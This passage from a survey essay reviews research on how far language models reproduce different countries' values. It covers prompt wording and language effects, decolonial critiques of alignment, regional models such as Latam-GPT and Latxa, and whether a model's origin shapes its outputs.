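Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a much bleaker conclusion about models of the same generation. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, they asked GPT-4o whether to save a life in one country or in another. It favoured some nationalities when it had to pick one, but chose "no preference"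 every time that option was available.

Khan and colleagues then told the models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier researchers, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that software had optimised using sample answers, the ratio was 1.94. They concluded that people in other countries are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate it.

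These ratios are probably inflated, because they compare a country's average answer with a model's choice of one of four options. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the national average is 0.5, the nearest option is 0.17 away, which is more than the spread between countries. Individual citizens would also do badly on this test. In the 40/30/20/10 population above, answers average 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.33, almost three times the spread between countries. A ratio of 1.94 may therefore be no worse than a randomly chosen citizen would get, but Khan and colleagues did not test citizens for comparison.

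The ratio of 6.14 seems too large. Multiplying it by 0.114 gives about 0.7, while a model that answered at random would usually be only about 0.4 from the national average. This arithmetic is rough, but it is a reason not to rely on the figure. The results on format are more reliable because they compare a model's answers under one layout with its answers under another. They agree with Nguyen and Ahmad's finding that the tone of the instructions can move a model a long way on the cultural map.

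### What newer models do

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested cultural prompting on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, for six countries. Seven moved closer to the country they were told to represent. The models had difficulty representing Japan and China, even though two of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The most recent results are better. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four 2026 models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. They asked each model what share of a population would choose each option, which removes the mismatch between a single choice and a national average. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers lay 0.49 to 0.62 from a country's latest position on the map. Naming the country cut this to between 0.15 and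 0.24. For scale, the average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map. The fit was best for Iran (0.09) and worst for Thailand (0.40), and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst.

The portraits were somewhat out of date. The survey that best matched a model's portrait of a country was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model, and adding the year to the prompt did not help. The models also understated change, reproducing only about half to two-thirds of the movement in ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction. In six other countries, values had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 attempts. A user who asks for "Indonesian values" may therefore get those of several years ago.

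Daryani and colleagues asked models for whole distributions but scored positions on the map, which depend only on averages. Their results show that recent models can place a country well, but not that they reproduce the disagreement within it, which is the point of matching.

The wording of the request matters too. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 WVS questions to four models in the local languages of 13 countries, and compared using the language alone with adding one of three phrases. The figures show how much the gap between the model's answers and the country's real ones shrank compared with asking in English without an added phrase, where the gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. A negative figure means the gap grew.

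| Model | Language alone | "I am from..." | "Answer as if you are from..." | "How do you think someone from... would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Even the best phrase closed only about a fifth of the gap. Part of the remaining gap could not be closed, because the researchers compared one answer per question with a whole distribution. If the options in the 40/30/20/10 example form an ordered scale, the best possible single answer is still 0.27 from the population, and GPT-5.4's remaining gap was also 0.27. The gains were largest on religion and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India. They were smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's answers got worse, as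 GPT-4o's did for Finland. Models seem to handle large, well-known cultural differences better than small ones.

Changing the language is no substitute for naming the country. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) also found this with ten models and 11 languages. Naming a culture helped more than switching to its language, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. In *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), researchers placed the default answers of a system called JEV on a scale from its American persona (0) to its Saudi one (1). The default was 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. Language can still affect answers when the country is named, but not consistently. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* reports that when users wrote in their own language as well as naming their country, Claude's advice became more collectivist and Gemini's less so. Haslett and colleagues found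 that on WVS questions, using the matching language helped models take on a nationality. Language is also a poor stand-in for culture because different cultures, such as Egypt's and Morocco's, can share a language.

### The default and the request

For three of the four models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested, answers came closest to real opinion when the prompt asked the model to predict what someone else would say, rather than to speak as that person. Daryani and colleagues also got their good results by asking models to estimate a population's answers. Current models are thus better at describing what a population believes than at answering as its members would.

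The difference matters for the human-rights objection. A model can report that most Tajik respondents did not call wife-beating "never" justifiable without endorsing their view, and a Tajik women's organisation might want that fact. But if the model tells a Tajik husband, as its own advice, that wife-beating can be justified, it has endorsed the belief. Supporters of steering can accept the report and reject the endorsement, because the user has asked about a named culture and knows whose view the answer gives. This is harder for supporters of matching, because a default answer does not name a culture and a reader will usually take it as the model's own view.

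Steering a model toward a named culture does not help someone who asks whether to leave a marriage and does not mention a country. That person has not asked for a survey result or a role-play, and any advice the model gives will favour some people's values over others'.

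## Local models and local control

For most people in the world, a foreign company decides whose values a model's advice favours. The company also chooses the training text, defines which requests are harmful, and determines which cultures the model can imitate and how well. A user in Nairobi can ask for a Kenyan point of view, but the answer is the company's portrayal of Kenya, and the next release may change it. Critics of this arrangement would object even if a model matched Kenyan opinion perfectly, because Kenyans would still depend on the company to keep it that way.

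### Alignment as a colonial practice

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, traces the problem to colonial history. Scholars use "coloniality" to mean domination that outlasts colonial rule, including domination over what counts as knowledge. Earlier writers had applied the idea to AI companies' use of cheap labour, data and surveillance. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) extends it to alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developer wants. Varshney calls a company a "metropole", the ruling centre of an empire, if it treats its own Western ethics as universally correct and excludes other views of right and wrong.

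He points out that colonisers changed people's morals as well as their governments. He quotes the scholar Igboin, who writes that colonial rule in Africa "disrupted the traditional machinery of moral homogeneity and practice". He also cites Ranganathan, who argues that colonisers in India presented Western philosophy as rational and secular and dismissed South Asian moral philosophy as religion.

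Varshney's remedy is openness, beginning with the models. Customers who can reach a model only through a company's servers must accept the company's rules. If the company releases the weights (the model's internal numbers), others can retrain it. Jacaranda Health, an organisation working in East Africa, built UlizaLlama by training Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens, or word pieces, of Kiswahili. UlizaLlama answers questions about health and farming. Varshney also wants openness to society and to "excluded knowledges", the ways of knowing that colonisers suppressed. People pass some of these on through music, drama or ceremony, and a model trained on text can learn them only if someone has written about them.

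Varshney takes his moral framework from Hindu philosophy, which has no single founder, book or dogma. One verse of the Vedas, its oldest scriptures, describes many wise ways to reach the one truth, and some Indian schools reject the Vedas altogether. *Dharma* is right conduct, and *viśeṣa-dharma* is the part of it that depends on context, so what is right in one setting may be wrong in another. For AI, this means the organisation using a model should be able to set the model's values for that use. Low-rank adaptation, one of the techniques he describes, makes this fairly cheap. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments to add to them, so a clinic and a bank could share one base model and give it different rules.

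Context-specific duty leaves open who speaks for a context. A health ministry, a clinic and its patients may disagree about what a model should tell a pregnant teenager. Peter and Devlin (2025) address this question more directly in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, starting from the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that powerful institutions shape what people accept as knowledge, which in turn makes the institutions' power seem normal. Training text contains many views, and alignment lets a company choose which ones the model repeats. Peter and Devlin accept that developers have a reason to filter out abuse, but object to companies alone defining "harmful" and "helpful".

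They ask for context, pluralism and participation. Developers should say whom they are aligning a model to and for what use, since a chatbot that advises voters needs different rules from a character in a video game. Developers should also let conflicting views coexist instead of using a vote to reduce them to one set of principles. The people affected should have power over the finished model, which consultation rarely gives them. In one consultation, about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for Anthropic's models. Anthropic then adopted only one of those principles, according to Peter and Devlin, although the public's list overlapped little with its own.

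Peter and Devlin also question Atari and colleagues' proposal to use a more diverse group of annotators. Annotators often work under pressure and tend to give the answers they think the client wants. An annotator in Nairobi who applies a Californian company's guidelines may therefore add little that is Kenyan.

### Data, ownership and authority

Calls for local AI often combine three demands. Local data means training the model on local text and images. Local ownership means a local institution holds the model and can run it without a foreign company's permission. Local authority over values means local people decide what the model should recommend, refuse or leave open.

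Meeting one demand does not meet the others. An American company could license every newspaper in Peru and still keep full control of its model. A government could own a model whose refusals all came from the American company that first trained it. *Using Generative AI to Co-Design Digital Mental Health Interventions With Adolescents*, a study in rural South Africa, found a strong Western bias in the image generator Midjourney. It recommends adding African languages and images to training data and letting communities keep control of the data they contribute.

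### Latam-GPT, a regional model on an American base

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America and the Caribbean, in February 2026. More than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists in eight countries supported the project, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. The model's data included court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, an independent assessment by Vladimir Araujo (2026), puts the total at about 230 billion words, which the project had permission to use.

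Training a model of this size from scratch takes a great deal of computing. Florez (2026), in *LatamGPT*, a presentation about the project, estimates it with a standard formula:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens = 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³

Florez converts this to 39 days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips. That is optimistic because each chip would have to perform nearly 2 quadrillion operations a second, about its advertised maximum, and real training runs are much less efficient.

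CENIA instead adapted Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had already trained. It used continued pretraining, in which engineers train an existing model further to predict the next word, this time in new text, and adjust its weights slightly after each error. CENIA used about 300 billion tokens, which by the same formula takes 15% of the computing in Florez's estimate. It then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and hold conversations. Adapting a model this way risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which the adjustments for new text damage what the model had learned.

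CENIA released the weights on 1 June 2026 without benchmark scores, so Araujo ran his own tests. The table compares Latam-GPT with Meta's own chat version of Llama and two newer, smaller models. Scores are out of 100. All the tests are in Spanish except CHOCLO, whose language Araujo does not specify.

| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (Latin American culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
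| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |

Latam-GPT scored highest on regional culture, but only 1.9 points above Llama. Araujo credits training on regional text for Latam-GPT's lead over the newer models. But Llama, without that text, already beat Gemma by 6.3 points, so most of Latam-GPT's 8.2-point lead over Gemma probably came from Meta's training of Llama. The Latam-GPT project also created the CHOCLO test, and none of these tests measures whether the model's values are closer to those of Latin Americans.

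The losses elsewhere are larger. Araujo attributes them to catastrophic forgetting, but his comparison cannot establish that. The Llama in the table is Meta's Instruct version, which Meta had already fine-tuned, as his other post on the model, *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, explains. Some of the gap may therefore reflect better fine-tuning at Meta. A fairer test would apply CENIA's fine-tuning to Meta's raw model without training it on the regional text.

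Latam-GPT gives the region limited independence. CENIA's model card places it under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, with the notice "Built with Llama". Meta cannot switch off a copy that a university in Lima has downloaded, but a better successor will need either another company's free base model or the money to train one from scratch. The region gained some authority over the model's values, because CENIA did its own fine-tuning and did not have to keep the refusals Meta had built into its chat version. That authority also has limits within the region, since the model card lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported, although Araujo reports that the training text included Indigenous languages.

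The same method produced a larger gain in Basque. HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, adapted the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B. HiTZ's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2* reports that the adapted model beat Meta's version by a large margin on Basque tests. The adapted model ranked third in a public contest, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Llama probably had much more room to improve in Basque than in Spanish, which would explain the larger gain. But because HiTZ started from the Instruct version, its model also built on Meta's choices about how a chatbot should behave.

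### Whether a model's origin changes its values

A national model would do more for local values if models generally took on the culture of the country where they were built. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that they largely do. On psychological questionnaires, two versions of ChatGPT and two of ErnieBot, from the Chinese company Baidu, mostly reflected the norms and thinking styles of their developers' home cultures. In a further experiment, people whose culture matched the model's came up with more useful solutions to local problems, though not more novel ones, and had no such advantage on global problems. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a four-page workshop paper, similarly found that Western models put "Autonomy" first and Chinese models "Harmony".

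These results can be consistent with those of Haslett and colleagues, who found that Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents, although the two seem to contradict each other. For example, if Chinese respondents average 3 on a ten-point question and Americans 7, a Chinese model that answers 6 is closer to Chinese opinion than an American model that answers 8, but it is still closer to American opinion. A comparison between models can therefore show that a model's origin affects its answers without showing that a local model represents local people.

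A model's origin shows more clearly in politics. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes a study of how models portray political figures. Western models favoured people associated with human rights and inclusivity, while Chinese models favoured those associated with state stability and were harsher on Chinese dissidents. Models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured supporters of free markets.

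The language of a prompt can matter more than the model's origin, though. *Clash of Languages* (Wang, 2026) had 11 models from five countries write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. Some passages argued for a position, some argued against it and some were meant to be neutral. For each combination of model, language and topic, a simple classifier learned to separate the two sides and then scored where the neutral passages fell between them. Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in these scores as the choice of model did. The models also tended to shift in the same way, and each model's pattern across languages and topics correlated at 0.61 with the average of the other ten.

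Wang concludes that switching models would not remove the bias. This weakens the case for building a national model to avoid political slant, but it does not show that a model's origin is irrelevant, because the comparison is with the effect of choosing among 11 models, not the effect of their countries of origin. The method measures each model's neutrality relative to what that model writes for and against a position, so it cannot show whether the model's values are close to those of any population.

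Other tests of language give conflicting results, partly because they use different tasks. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences when researchers translated questions about international disputes into Russian, French and Chinese. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote in Swiss referendums in the country's four languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four on 97.9% of the votes, but a model from the French company Mistral did so on only 50%. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026), which used 36,000 prompts, found that results also vary by topic. Language had the larger effect on issues related to China, while a model's origin better predicted bias on American governance and foreign policy.

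### The stage at which models narrow

A local institution that cannot afford to train a model from scratch may still be able to fine-tune one, so it matters whether cultural bias enters early or late in training. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions that name no country, such as what values shape family life. They put these to eight chat models in 24 languages and told the models to choose a place themselves. The models most often chose a country where the language of the question is official. Otherwise, they mostly chose Japan or the United States.

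They then compared raw models with their instruction-tuned versions, in English only. The tuned versions mostly named more countries but concentrated more heavily on a few. One version of Llama went from naming 109 countries to 174, while the evenness of its mentions fell from 0.78 to 0.66, where 1 is perfectly even. Evenness fell for every model except one version of Google's Gemma, which rose by 0.01. For the open model OLMo, whose developers release versions from intermediate stages of training, most of the change came with fine-tuning on example answers. In one version, evenness dropped from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage and ended at 0.64.

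A model can name Japan as an example without holding Japanese values, but *Location Not Found* supports the finding with a different kind of question. It asked 32 models, in 12 languages, about things that vary by country, such as laws and units of measurement. The models leaned toward American answers even in languages other than English, and instruction tuning made this worse. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) suggests that this happens because developers increasingly devote the later stages of training to reasoning, coding and mathematics, which leaves little room for cultural material.

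This strengthens the case for doing the later stages locally, as CENIA did, but doing them locally does not guarantee the result. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made Llama more likely to put a person's preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral less likely to do so. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on a culture brought them closer to that group but sharply reduced the variety of their answers. A Chilean institution could therefore replace an American default with an equally narrow Chilean one.

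### Cost, the state and satisfied users

Building a model strains the resources of small language communities most. *Latxa euskarazko hizkuntza-eredua* (Pérez, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Basque team gathered 4.3 million documents, or about 4.2 billion words, which is less than 2% of Latam-GPT's total. Training the largest model would have taken 180 weeks on a single chip, so the team used 256 chips at once on the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. Many other language communities have less text and no access to such a supercomputer. Brookings argues that Latin America's independence in AI depends on the political will to keep investing, since a model soon goes out of date.

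Araujo suggests that the region should focus on data instead. Any model could use a well-curated collection of Latin American text, either in training or by searching it before answering. That would meet the demand for local data cheaply, but companies would still decide which values their models follow. The approach would also depend on companies using the material. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models use less local and diverse news than search engines do.

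A national model may also reflect the views of a government or an elite. The Chinese models' harshness toward dissidents is a clear case of local origin making a difference that suits the state. Varshney, like Peter and Devlin, wants communities to shape models for particular uses, as Jacaranda Health did, and does not ask for national control as such. This approach reduces the danger of a single official view, but such groups can rarely afford to do more than adapt someone else's open model, and someone still has to decide who represents the community.

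Finally, many people outside the West may not want to replace existing models. Researchers interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries, and those in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) were generally positive about the models. Professionals are more likely than their compatriots to be educated, well off and online, and Atari and colleagues found that GPT's answers most resemble those of rich and connected populations. The interviewees' satisfaction is therefore little evidence of how well the models would serve a farmer or a speaker of a small language. People can also find a tool useful and still want a say in its rules. But the interviews are evidence against any policy that would make people give up stronger foreign models for a local one. Latam-GPT, for example, scored 37 points below Gemma on academic subjects.
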